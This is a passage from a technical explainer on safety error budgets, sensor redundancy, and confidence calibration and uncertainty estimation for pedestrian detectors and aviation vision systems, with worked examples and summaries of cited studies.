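4. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is at most $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ in ordinary scenes and $2.06 \times 10^{-3}$ in crowded ones. Weighted by how common each type of scene is, this gives about $10^{-4}$ per approach.
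5. They then assumed that the car meets a stationary car at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart, and that every dangerous sequence of misses ends in a crash. The result is at most $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ crashes per frame.

The last figure is a rate per frame, so it can't be compared directly with the $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour in the EU footnote, although the numbers are close. At 36,000 frames per hour, it amounts to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours. No carmaker could accept that rate, but it is only an upper bound, and the assumptions in the last step are deliberately cautious.

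Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the bound, although they make up less than 5% of all scenes. This is mainly because the test data contained only 67 suitable frames from crowded scenes and 1,479 from ordinary ones. The measured miss rate was lower in crowded scenes, at 4.5%. If that were the true rate, the probability of a dangerous sequence would be about one in ten million instead of one in 500. Collecting more images of crowded streets might therefore improve the result far more than improving the detector.

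Salay and colleagues concede that independence is a reasonable assumption only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stationary car in 10,000 is so unusual that the detector never finds it, perhaps a low trailer carrying a boat. These cars would add $10^{-4}$ per approach to the estimate, doubling it, however well the tracker works.

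In aviation, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from a safety limit and works down to the network. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Failure of the system is a minor failure condition because the pilots are already supposed to be looking out for the signs. The safety analysis allows $4 \times 10^{-4}$ missed warnings per flight and assumes two signs per flight, which gives a limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ missed warnings per taxi operation.

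The camera delivers 12 frames in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If errors are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of frames and still meet the safety limit. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 10%, which many detectors could probably meet. The permitted miss rate would rise to just over 17% if the software required only five detections, and fall to between 8% and 9% if it required seven. The same safety limit can therefore lead to quite different requirements for the network, depending on a setting in ordinary software.

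The calculation treats the network's errors as random, although successive frames from a moving aircraft are not independent. Pai acknowledges this, but argues that the requirement remains valid because random errors lie between the best case and the worst, and because engineers must test the finished system on real image sequences. The second reason is much stronger than the first. If the errors were perfectly correlated, a network that missed the sign in 10% of frames would miss 10% of all signs, 500 times the limit. Engineers must therefore test the $2 \times 10^{-4}$ limit directly as well as the per-frame requirement, which would take about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign for 95% confidence.

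Pai leaves false alarms to future work and concedes that omitting them makes the present requirements "more optimistic than they should be." Requiring fewer detections to trigger the warning would reduce misses, but it would also make it easier for a poster or another sign to set it off.

EASA and Daedalean's report shows how the pilot's role affects the error budget for a network that detects other aircraft. EASA rates a failure to warn of another aircraft on a collision course as hazardous when a pilot is on board and catastrophic when the aircraft flies itself. Under the limits for large aeroplanes, the catastrophic rating would make the permitted failure rate 100 times lower for the same network. The public version of the report omits the fault tree and the tracking analysis for confidentiality, so readers cannot follow how errors in single frames would add up to a failure of the whole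 system.

### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can make a demanding budget much easier to meet. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, and either can trigger the brakes. Each sensor alone misses 100 times as often as the budget of $10^{-5}$ allows. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters, which is a tenth of the budget.

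If each sensor has a miss probability $p$ and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

With $p = 10^{-3}$ and a correlation of only 0.01, the formula gives $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 11 times the result for independent errors and slightly over the budget. The result is higher because the radar now misses 1.1% of the pedestrians the camera missed, instead of 0.1%. Heavy rain could easily have this effect, as could a pedestrian half hidden behind a metal barrier.

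It is also hard to show that the correlation is low enough. Even at $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, the two sensors fail together only once in about 90,000 encounters, or 900,000 hours of driving in the example. Observing enough joint failures to estimate the correlation would take almost as much testing as measuring the pair's failure rate directly.

How the car combines its sensors also affects false alarms. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, their false alarms add up, so two sensors that each just meet the phantom-braking limit exceed it together. If both have to agree, false alarms become much rarer, but the car misses a pedestrian whenever either sensor does, about once in 500 encounters. A majority vote among three sensors can reduce both kinds of error. The miss rate would be about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ if the errors were independent, and again much higher if they were not.

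Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has made redundancy central to its safety case for automated cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye engineers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argue that a maker can test separate perception subsystems with far less driving than the complete system would need. The subsystems' errors can be correlated, as long as joint errors are at most $c$ times as frequent as they would be with independent errors, for some modest number $c$. In the example above, a correlation of 0.01 gives a $c$ of 11. The mathematics is sound, but the maker still needs evidence that $c$ is small, and the most direct evidence comes from the long test drives that the method is meant to replace.

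Berk and colleagues, who study the reliability of vehicle sensors, therefore include the dependence between sensor errors in their statistical models. The more the errors depend on each other, the less a second sensor reduces the testing needed.

Developing programs separately may not make their errors independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities separately write 27 programs from the same specification. Most of the programs were very reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

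Neural networks have even more opportunities to share errors, because developers often train them on the same images. The landing system in the FAA's report uses four networks to locate the runway's edges and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. All four have the same architecture and differ mainly in the random values their training started from. According to the report, developers must justify the claim that such networks have no common failure modes. The four networks also depend on a separate detector, which must first find the runway and crop the image to it. On one test flight at dusk, outside the conditions Daedalean had designed the system for, the detector found no runway, so the system had no network outputs to compare.

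## Measuring and correcting calibration

An engineer can estimate a detector's errors by adding up its confidences only if those confidences are calibrated. Engineers can measure and correct calibration fairly well at confidences around 90%, but they seldom have enough data to do either at the much higher confidences that a strict error budget requires.

### Definitions

The usual definition looks only at the class that the network ranks highest. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

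$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ is the true class and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence.

This definition pools the classes, so errors in one can hide behind another. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, half of them "car" and half "pedestrian". If all 500 cars are right but only 400 of the pedestrians are, 900 answers are right in total and the classifier counts as calibrated, although it is overconfident about pedestrians. Class-wise calibration rules this out by applying the test to each class $k$ and its probability $\hat{P}_k$ separately:

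$$P(Y = k \mid \hat{P}_k = p) = p$$

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, also describes a stricter form of calibration, in which all the class probabilities have to be right at once. Lane notes this could matter for safety when the right action depends on a less likely outcome. For example, a car might need to brake for an object that is 80% likely to be a plastic bag if there is a 20% chance it is a child.

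For the runway camera, confidence takes the form of an interval. If $I_q(X)$ is the interval that the system calculates from image $X$ for a stated probability $q$, calibration means

$$P(Y \in I_q(X)) = q$$

In 1,000 landings, the true position should lie inside the 95% interval about 950 times.

### Expected calibration error

Few outputs share exactly the same confidence, so engineers group similar ones into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

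$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ outputs. Their mean confidence is $\text{conf}_m$, and the fraction that are correct is $\text{acc}_m$. The table gives invented results for 1,000 boxes from a pedestrian detector.

| Confidence | Boxes | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
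| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.020 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 4%. Engineers sometimes instead report the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 5% here. Lane thinks this maximum may suit safety-critical uses best, but it can be misleading when a bin holds only a few outputs.

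The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the engineer puts all 1,000 boxes into one bin, the mean confidence is 0.85 and the share correct is 0.82, so the ECE falls to 3% because the detector's underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of its overconfidence elsewhere. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Half of the boxes in the top bin might have a confidence of 0.94 and all be right, while the other half have a confidence of 1.00 and are right only 86% of the time. The true gaps are 6 and 14 points, but the table still shows a gap of 4.

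Small samples bias ECE upwards. If a bin holds 100 boxes whose stated and true probabilities are both 90%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 2.4 percentage points between the stated probability and the observed frequency. With 10,000 boxes, the gap is about 0.24 points. A perfectly calibrated detector therefore appears to improve as the test set grows, and Lane warns against comparing ECE values from data sets of different sizes.

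For safety, the ECE's worst fault may be that it barely changes when very small probabilities are wrong. In the earlier example of a car fleet, the software discarded 100,000 boxes with an average confidence of 0.002, which implied that 200 of them contained a pedestrian. If the true share were 1%, 1,000 of them would contain one. The estimate would be too low by a factor of five, but the gap would be only 0.008, so the ECE on these boxes would be below 1%.

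### Scoring rules and sharpness

The earlier detector that gives every candidate box a confidence of 0.3 is useless, even though its ECE is zero. Scoring rules, which penalize each forecast according to the outcome, can reveal this problem. The best known is the Brier score, the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if not.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability minimises the expected penalty. To check this for the Brier score, suppose the true probability is $p$. A forecast of $c$ has an expected penalty of

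$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is $2(c-p)$, which is zero only at $c = p$, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The absolute error $|c-y|$ lacks this property. Its expected value is linear in $c$, so when the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 100% gets the lowest expected penalty.

With pedestrians in 30% of the boxes, the constant forecast of 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.21. Now suppose that a second detector gives 0.9 to a quarter of the boxes and 0.1 to the rest, and is right about both. It is calibrated too, but its score is only 0.09. Statisticians separate the score into three terms:

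$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration and is zero for both detectors. Uncertainty depends only on how common pedestrians are and is 0.21 for both. The difference comes from resolution, also called sharpness, which measures how well the forecasts separate boxes with pedestrians from boxes without. It is zero for the constant forecast and 0.12 for the second detector. Intervals can also be calibrated but uninformative. If the runway camera always reported the range that contained 95% of past positions, regardless of the image, its interval would be calibrated but would not help with landing.

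Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, $-\ln$ of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Going from 99% to 99.999% confidence in a wrong answer raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 11.5, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.98 to 1.00. The heavier penalty seems right for a safety function, but it also means a few wrongly labelled images can dominate the score.

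### Correcting the confidence

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular:

1. Train the network as usual and leave its weights alone from then on.
2. Set aside labelled images that the network has not trained on.
3. Divide all the raw scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax function.
4. Choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average logarithmic score on those images.
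5. Use the same $T$ for every image from then on.

In the earlier softmax example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 gave 94% confidence in "pedestrian". With $T = 2$, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 74%. If only about 740 of 1,000 such patches in the labelled set contained a pedestrian, the best temperature would be close to 2. Changing the temperature does not change which class scores highest, so the network makes the same mistakes as before.

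Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each confidence with an observed frequency, but never lets a higher original confidence lead to a lower corrected one. Suppose boxes are right 76% of the time when scored near 0.80, 72% near 0.85, and 88% near 0.90. The first two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and, if they are the same size, gives both 74%. However, if the 500 highest-scored boxes all happen to be right, isotonic regression assigns them a confidence of 100%, even though the data cannot rule out an error rate of 0.6%.

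Many networks trained on the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, are still overconfident and need correction. The true probabilities give the best average score over all possible images, but training minimises the score on a limited set. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the score further only by becoming more confident. This even helped accuracy in one of their experiments, where the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on test images got worse. An engineer who chooses between networks by accuracy may therefore pick one that is less well calibrated.

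### Are current networks overconfident?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the large neural networks they tested usually had an expected calibration error (ECE) of between 4% and 10%. Small networks from about a decade earlier had typically been well calibrated. The worst result came from a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, with an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3% and isotonic regression to 5.0%, while a correction with about 10,000 parameters overfitted and raised it to 25.5%.

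People still cite this result as a general fact about neural networks, but it no longer holds generally. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the leading image models of its time were well calibrated, and that architecture mattered more than size. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found the opposite error, underconfidence, in newer models. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of images correctly on the standard ImageNet test, but its underconfidence gave it an ECE of 9.4%. The Vision Transformer, an older and less accurate model, had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively. Isotonic regression did better than temperature scaling on every model in this study, the reverse of the 2017 result for the 110-layer network.

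Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can also state their confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested this and found that most models without specific training in visual reasoning were overconfident, with an ECE above 25% in most settings. Newer models may do better, but their stated confidence still needs a separate check.

Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in safety-critical fields, where people prefer caution. This does not apply to a pedestrian detector, because low confidence that a pedestrian is present amounts to high confidence that the road is empty. If the software discards boxes that score below 0.5, and the detector gives a score of 0.45 to boxes that contain a pedestrian 60% of the time, the car will fail to brake for people when it should.

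The pattern from ImageNet did not hold in tests on four sets of medical images. A carmaker therefore cannot look up whether its type of network is overconfident, and has to measure calibration on its own road images. Even then, a correction based on those images may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

### What changes for detectors

To calibrate a detector, engineers first have to decide when a predicted box is correct. They usually compare it with a box that a person drew, and divide the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and a detection commonly counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

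The IoU rule is stricter for small objects. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared drone images where some people are only 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the detector places a box of that size 2 pixels too far to the side and 1 pixel too high, the IoU is 0.30 and the detection counts as wrong. The same shift on a box of 32 by 96 pixels leaves an IoU of about 0.87. They used a different measure, which depends on the shift in pixels and not on the person's size. Among detections where no other nearby person could cause confusion, 83.8% of those that IoU had counted as wrong were correct by this measure.

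The choice affects training as well as testing. Some developers add a training penalty for any gap between a box's confidence and its correctness. When Zhang and Su used IoU to measure correctness in this penalty, the calibration error rose in all three groups of images, from 6.9% to 7.6% in the group with the faintest people. The penalty had trained the network to give low confidence to correctly placed boxes.

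For a car, a tolerance in metres would make more sense than either measure. If a pedestrian is half a metre wide, a 2-pixel shift is 25 centimetres for the distant person and 3 centimetres for the near one. Neither error is likely to change whether the car should brake.

Calibration can also vary with a box's position and size. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore groups boxes into cells by confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, and measures the calibration error in each cell. Dividing each of these five variables into five ranges gives 3,125 cells, all of which need labelled boxes. *Beyond Classification* (2023) avoids fixed cells by averaging smoothly over similar detections, though this cannot make up for a lack of data.

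Objects that a detector misses are harder to include in a measure of calibration. The definition in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) leaves them out, as the paper points out. By that definition, a detector that reports only the 100 easiest of 1,000 pedestrians and one false box, all with 99% confidence, is almost perfectly calibrated. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues argue in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that the usual ways of evaluating detector calibration have led researchers to wrong conclusions. According to Zhang and Su, the objections in that paper include the neglect of missed objects, and under its own evaluation plain isotonic regression clearly beat a detector specially trained for calibration.

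*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) also examined the probability that detectors assign to "background", or no object. The highest probability in each prediction was fairly well calibrated, but the others were not. In some cases the detectors were underconfident about objects and overconfident about background, which is the dangerous kind of error for a pedestrian detector. The review also found that the software that merges and discards boxes changes calibration considerably. Engineers should therefore measure calibration on the boxes that the braking system receives, and also count missed pedestrians.

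### Calibration at 99.99%

Researchers generally regard an ECE of 1% as a good result, but it is 1,000 times the error budget of $10^{-5}$ in the earlier pedestrian example. Suppose a network classifies the lane ahead as clear a million times, each time with 99.999% confidence. If it is calibrated, about 10 of these outputs are wrong. If it is right only 99% of the time, 10,000 are wrong, and the ECE for these outputs is still just under 1%. An ECE of 1% over all outputs therefore doesn't establish which of these error rates is closer to the truth for the most confident ones.

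The engineer therefore has to test the most confident outputs separately. Suppose the aim is to show that outputs with a stated confidence of 99.99% are wrong at most once in 10,000 times. The rule from the phantom-braking example requires about 3 divided by the permitted error rate, or 30,000 independent cases without an error, to show this at a 95% confidence level.

| Stated model confidence | Error-free cases needed | Cases needed if one error is allowed |
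|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

All 30,000 cases have to come from the same confidence bin. If a tenth of the detector's outputs reach 99.99% confidence, the team needs about 300,000 outputs to find that many. The cases also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 30,000 in 50 minutes, but those images might show only a few hundred different pedestrians.

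As in the phantom-braking test, a system exactly at the limit passes only 5% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated network would nearly always fail. A team can confirm a high confidence only if the network is considerably more accurate than its confidence implies. To have at least an even chance of passing, the network must be wrong no more than about once in 43,000 times.

The labels have to be just as good. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked several standard sets of test images, including street scenes, and found objects missing from the original labels, and a few missing even from its own corrected labels. If the labels omit one pedestrian in 1,000, about 30 of 30,000 correct detections will look like errors, and even a perfect detector will fail the test. A person can inspect those 30 cases by hand, but that won't reveal pedestrians that both the labels and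 the detector missed.

Temperature scaling estimates $T$ from all the outputs and extrapolates to the highest confidences, where data are scarce. A small error in $T$ can therefore cause a large relative error in the estimated probability of error. With two classes, 99.99% confidence corresponds to a difference of 9.2 between the raw scores. If the right temperature is 10% higher than the one the engineer chose, the true probability of error is 2.3 in 10,000 instead of 1. At 90% confidence, the same mistake only raises the probability of error from 10% to 12%, which an ordinary calibration test could easily miss.

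Some evidence suggests that calibration is worst at the highest confidence levels. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven networks that work out the shape of a scene from images, a task closer to the runway camera's than to the pedestrian detector's. The networks were overconfident wherever the audit could compare them with measured data, and most of all where their confidence was highest. Longer training did not help. A correction with two constants removed most of the overconfidence for a data set as a whole but not for individual scenes, and a landing aircraft needs calibrated confidence for the particular scene in front of it.

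### Pedestrians at night

A model can be calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated for one group. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 boxes at 90% confidence, 900 by day and 100 at night. If 828 of the daytime boxes and 72 of the night ones are right, 90% are right overall and the calibration looks perfect. But the detector is right 92% of the time by day and only 72% at night. A single temperature cannot correct this, since any value that lowers the confidence at night also lowers it by day.

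*Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) points out that common checks do not test whether a stated uncertainty is reliable across different inputs. One remedy Lane describes is to split each bin into the two groups of inputs whose accuracy differs most, so that opposite errors no longer cancel. This requires knowing more about each image than its confidence score.

A detector's overall performance can hide much worse performance in particular conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) estimated a detector's chance of finding a person at 65% both overall and in clear daylight, but only 25% in fog at dawn or dusk. These figures measure detection rather than calibration, and the fog estimate is much less certain because it is based on less data.

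An uncertainty wrapper builds such differences into the confidence itself. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes it as a component outside the network that uses additional information, such as rain, darkness or GPS position, to sort cases into groups with a decision tree. The wrapper gives each group its own error probability, raised to allow for the sample size. For example, if the group "night and rain" has 6 errors in 300 cases, the observed rate is 2%, but at a 95% confidence level the wrapper would report about 3.9%, and with no errors in those 300 cases it would report 1%.

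This seems a better basis for a safety argument than a raw softmax score, because a shortage of data increases the reported uncertainty instead of going unnoticed. But it requires a lot of data. To support 99.99% in each of eight groups, such as adults and children by day and at night in dry and wet weather, the developer would need about 240,000 error-free cases. Cases with children on wet nights would be the hardest to collect. The wrapper also can't separate conditions that nobody thought to record.

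### Calibration and ranking

Suppose one network gives 99% confidence to 900 right answers and 95% to 100 wrong ones. It is overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would catch every error. Another network gives 90% to all 1,000 answers and is also right 900 times. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its right answers. An engineer needs calibration to estimate how many errors a fleet will make, but for the car to reject doubtful outputs, the network must rank right answers above wrong ones.

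Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores does little to improve how well they rank its detections. In one test in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), recalibration reduced calibration error from 15% to about 2%, but a score that depends only on the order of the detections stayed at 0.920.

Some methods make ranking worse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, measured the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a 110-layer network trained in the ordinary way on small photographs, this probability was 90.8%. With mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, it fell to 86.9%, although the ECE improved from 4.1% to 3.0%. With label smoothing, which replaces the 100% in the training labels with a slightly lower figure,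 it was 81.9%. Temperature scaling left the ranking almost unchanged or slightly worse.

Their explanation is that these training methods lower average confidence largely by making the network less confident in its right answers. The confidences of right and wrong answers then overlap more, so a threshold that catches the same number of errors rejects more right answers. In a car, that could mean more unnecessary braking or more requests for the driver to take over.

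The harm is not universal, since mixup slightly improved the ranking for another network on one of their measures. All the experiments used classifiers, not detectors. Calibration and ranking also need not conflict, because a strictly proper score rewards both. Zhu and colleagues report improving both by steering training towards "flat minima", where small changes to the network's weights barely affect its errors. But a lower ECE alone does not show that a network's confidence will help a car catch the network's mistakes, so engineers also have to measure the ranking.

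### DIN SPEC 92005

The German specification DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a free 46-page document on how to quantify uncertainty in machine learning. A consortium wrote it, not a full standards committee. It has separate clauses on calibration, overconfidence, statistical confidence, awareness of the situation in which the model is working, how people can interpret the uncertainty, and how the rest of the system uses it. These clauses contain both requirements and recommendations. One annex lists common calibration metrics and correction methods, and another works through the examples of a drone that combines several sensors to land and a system that recognises traffic signs.

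The traffic-sign example uses an uncertainty wrapper. In *DIN SPEC 92005*, Fraunhofer IESE recommends the specification as a major step forward. The institute is hardly neutral, because its expert Michael Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification and has published on uncertainty wrappers since 2019.

The specification sets no required level of calibration for safety functions. Its scope excludes the uncertainty criteria needed for assistance systems and for safety functions, such as DIN's example of "the detection of persons in a hazardous area". A carmaker can use the document to choose a metric and a correction method for its pedestrian detector, but must work out how much calibration error to allow from its own error budget.

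## Model confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A calibration test's result may no longer hold once the car leaves the conditions in which its maker collected the test images. Even a change in the mix of those conditions can make the result invalid. The earlier detector that was overconfident at night looked calibrated only because nine in ten of its test boxes came from daytime driving. In a northern winter, if half of the boxes came from driving in the dark, it would be right only 82% of the time at 90% confidence.

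Fog removes contrast from images, so a confidence score that used to go with a sharp outline may now go with a grey smudge. A new city brings different clothes and road markings, and a new camera may record the same coat in a different colour. These are all examples of distribution shift, and a single calibration temperature cannot adapt to them.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

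Suppose a network has to tell pedestrians from bollards and uses only their height. The bollards in its training data are about 1 metre tall and the pedestrians about 1.7 metres. The network puts the boundary halfway, at 1.35 metres, and for an object of height $h$ it calculates

$$P(\text{pedestrian}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(h - 1.35)}}$$

The formula gives a person 1.7 metres tall a 97% probability of being a pedestrian. It also classifies a 4-metre lamp post as a pedestrian, with only a 3 in a trillion chance that it is anything else, even though nothing in the training data was taller than two metres. The data determined how steeply the score rises near the boundary, and the formula continues that slope beyond the heights in the data. With a temperature of 2, the person's score falls to 85%, but the lamp post still gets 99.9998%.

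Many deep networks behave similarly. They use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the raw scores are made up of many straight pieces. Far enough from the training data in any direction, only one piece remains, and the scores usually keep rising or falling along it. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that such networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Pixel values are limited, so real images are never infinitely far away, and many strange images do get low scores, but nothing in the design of an ordinary classifier ensures that they will.

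### Estimating epistemic uncertainty

Several methods try to measure what the network has not learned. A deep ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting values. The system averages their probabilities and treats disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. For $M$ networks with outputs $p_m$, a common measure is

$$H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m]$$

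Here $H$ is the entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (50–50). If two networks both give 50% for "pedestrian", as they might for an ambiguous image, the measure is 0 because their predictions match. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, but the measure is 0.92 bits.

Five networks need about five times the computation of one. If a single pass takes 30 milliseconds on the car's computer, five in a row take 150, which is too slow for ten images a second. Developers can save some of this computation by sharing layers. In its comparison of methods, *GroupEnsemble* (2026) uses an ensemble of five detectors that share an encoder, the part that extracts features from the image, and runs their remaining layers one detector at a time to save memory.

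An ensemble works only if its members disagree where training data are scarce. Five networks that all rely on height would learn slightly different slopes but would all be almost certain about the lamp post. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions in practice.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with only one network. Dropout means switching off randomly chosen units inside the network, which developers often do during training. If they leave it on during operation and run the same image several times, the outputs differ, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. The weights take no more memory than a single network's, but the layers after the first dropout must run again for each sample. The method assumes that switching off random units imitates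 the range of networks that would fit the training data equally well. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, also describe a shortcut that treats the noise from dropout like a measurement error and calculates its effect on the output in a single pass.

Other single-pass methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, using the network's internal features. Keller and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from known points. For one training example at distance $d$, ignoring noise, their formula reduces to

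$$u = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly familiarity fades. With a training pedestrian of 1.7 metres and $\ell$ = 0.3 metres, a person of 1.8 metres gets an uncertainty of 0.11 and the lamp post gets practically 1. This method would therefore catch the case that the ensemble missed.

A Gaussian-process layer also adds little computation. When Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) added one to a network that predicts vehicle paths, in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, the time per prediction rose from 5.6 to 7.4 milliseconds. They measured this on a workstation graphics card, so the times on a car's embedded computer would differ, but a third more computation is much easier to accommodate than five times as much.

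Distance methods assume that a network's internal features separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. If the network registers only height, a 1.7-metre cardboard advertising figure has the same features as a pedestrian of the same height, so its distance from familiar inputs is zero. Researchers call this feature collapse. Manas and colleagues constrain the network's layers during training to make it less likely.

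Evidential methods change what the network outputs. Instead of a probability for each class, it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which works like a count of similar cases. With $K$ classes and $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$,

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Evidence of 49 for "pedestrian" and 49 for "bollard" gives a probability of 50% with an uncertainty of 0.02, so the image is ambiguous but familiar. No evidence for either also gives 50%, but with an uncertainty of 1. The method needs only one pass and a slightly different output layer. It also makes the most questionable assumption of all, that the network will output little evidence for inputs unlike any it trained on, even though ordinary training data contain no such inputs to teach it that. In the height example, the evidence could grow with height just as the raw score did. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep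 Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) classes evidential regression among the direct methods, most of which capture aleatoric uncertainty.

### How much calibration degrades

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared several of these methods on data that differed increasingly from the training data, and found that calibration worsened with every method. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, still cite that work when they call calibration under such shifts a challenge.

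Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, ran a similar test on two detectors that locate road users in three dimensions, one using cameras and one using lidar. They fitted the corrections on 40% of a validation set from Boston and Singapore and tested them on the rest. They then repeated the test with ten kinds of simulated corruption, each at three severities. The table gives the calibration error.

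| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| The same, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Isotonic regression was still better than no correction, but its error more than doubled for the camera and almost quadrupled for the lidar. The method in the last row also uses a measure of how closely each detection's internal features resemble those of correct detections in training. This helped only slightly with the corruptions, but it helped more with a camera detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

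Ensembles and dropout had worse calibration than the uncorrected detector even on normal data. The camera detector's calibration error was 9.1% with six networks and 9.5% with six dropout passes. A detector ensemble has to match boxes from different networks that belong to the same object, and in crowded scenes the software often merged neighbouring objects.

A shift in conditions also affects how many objects a detector misses at a given confidence threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, chose a threshold on clear days so that a standard detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night it missed 28% to 36%. New thresholds for night images brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not brake for all of them, so changing the threshold alone would not make this detector usable at night.

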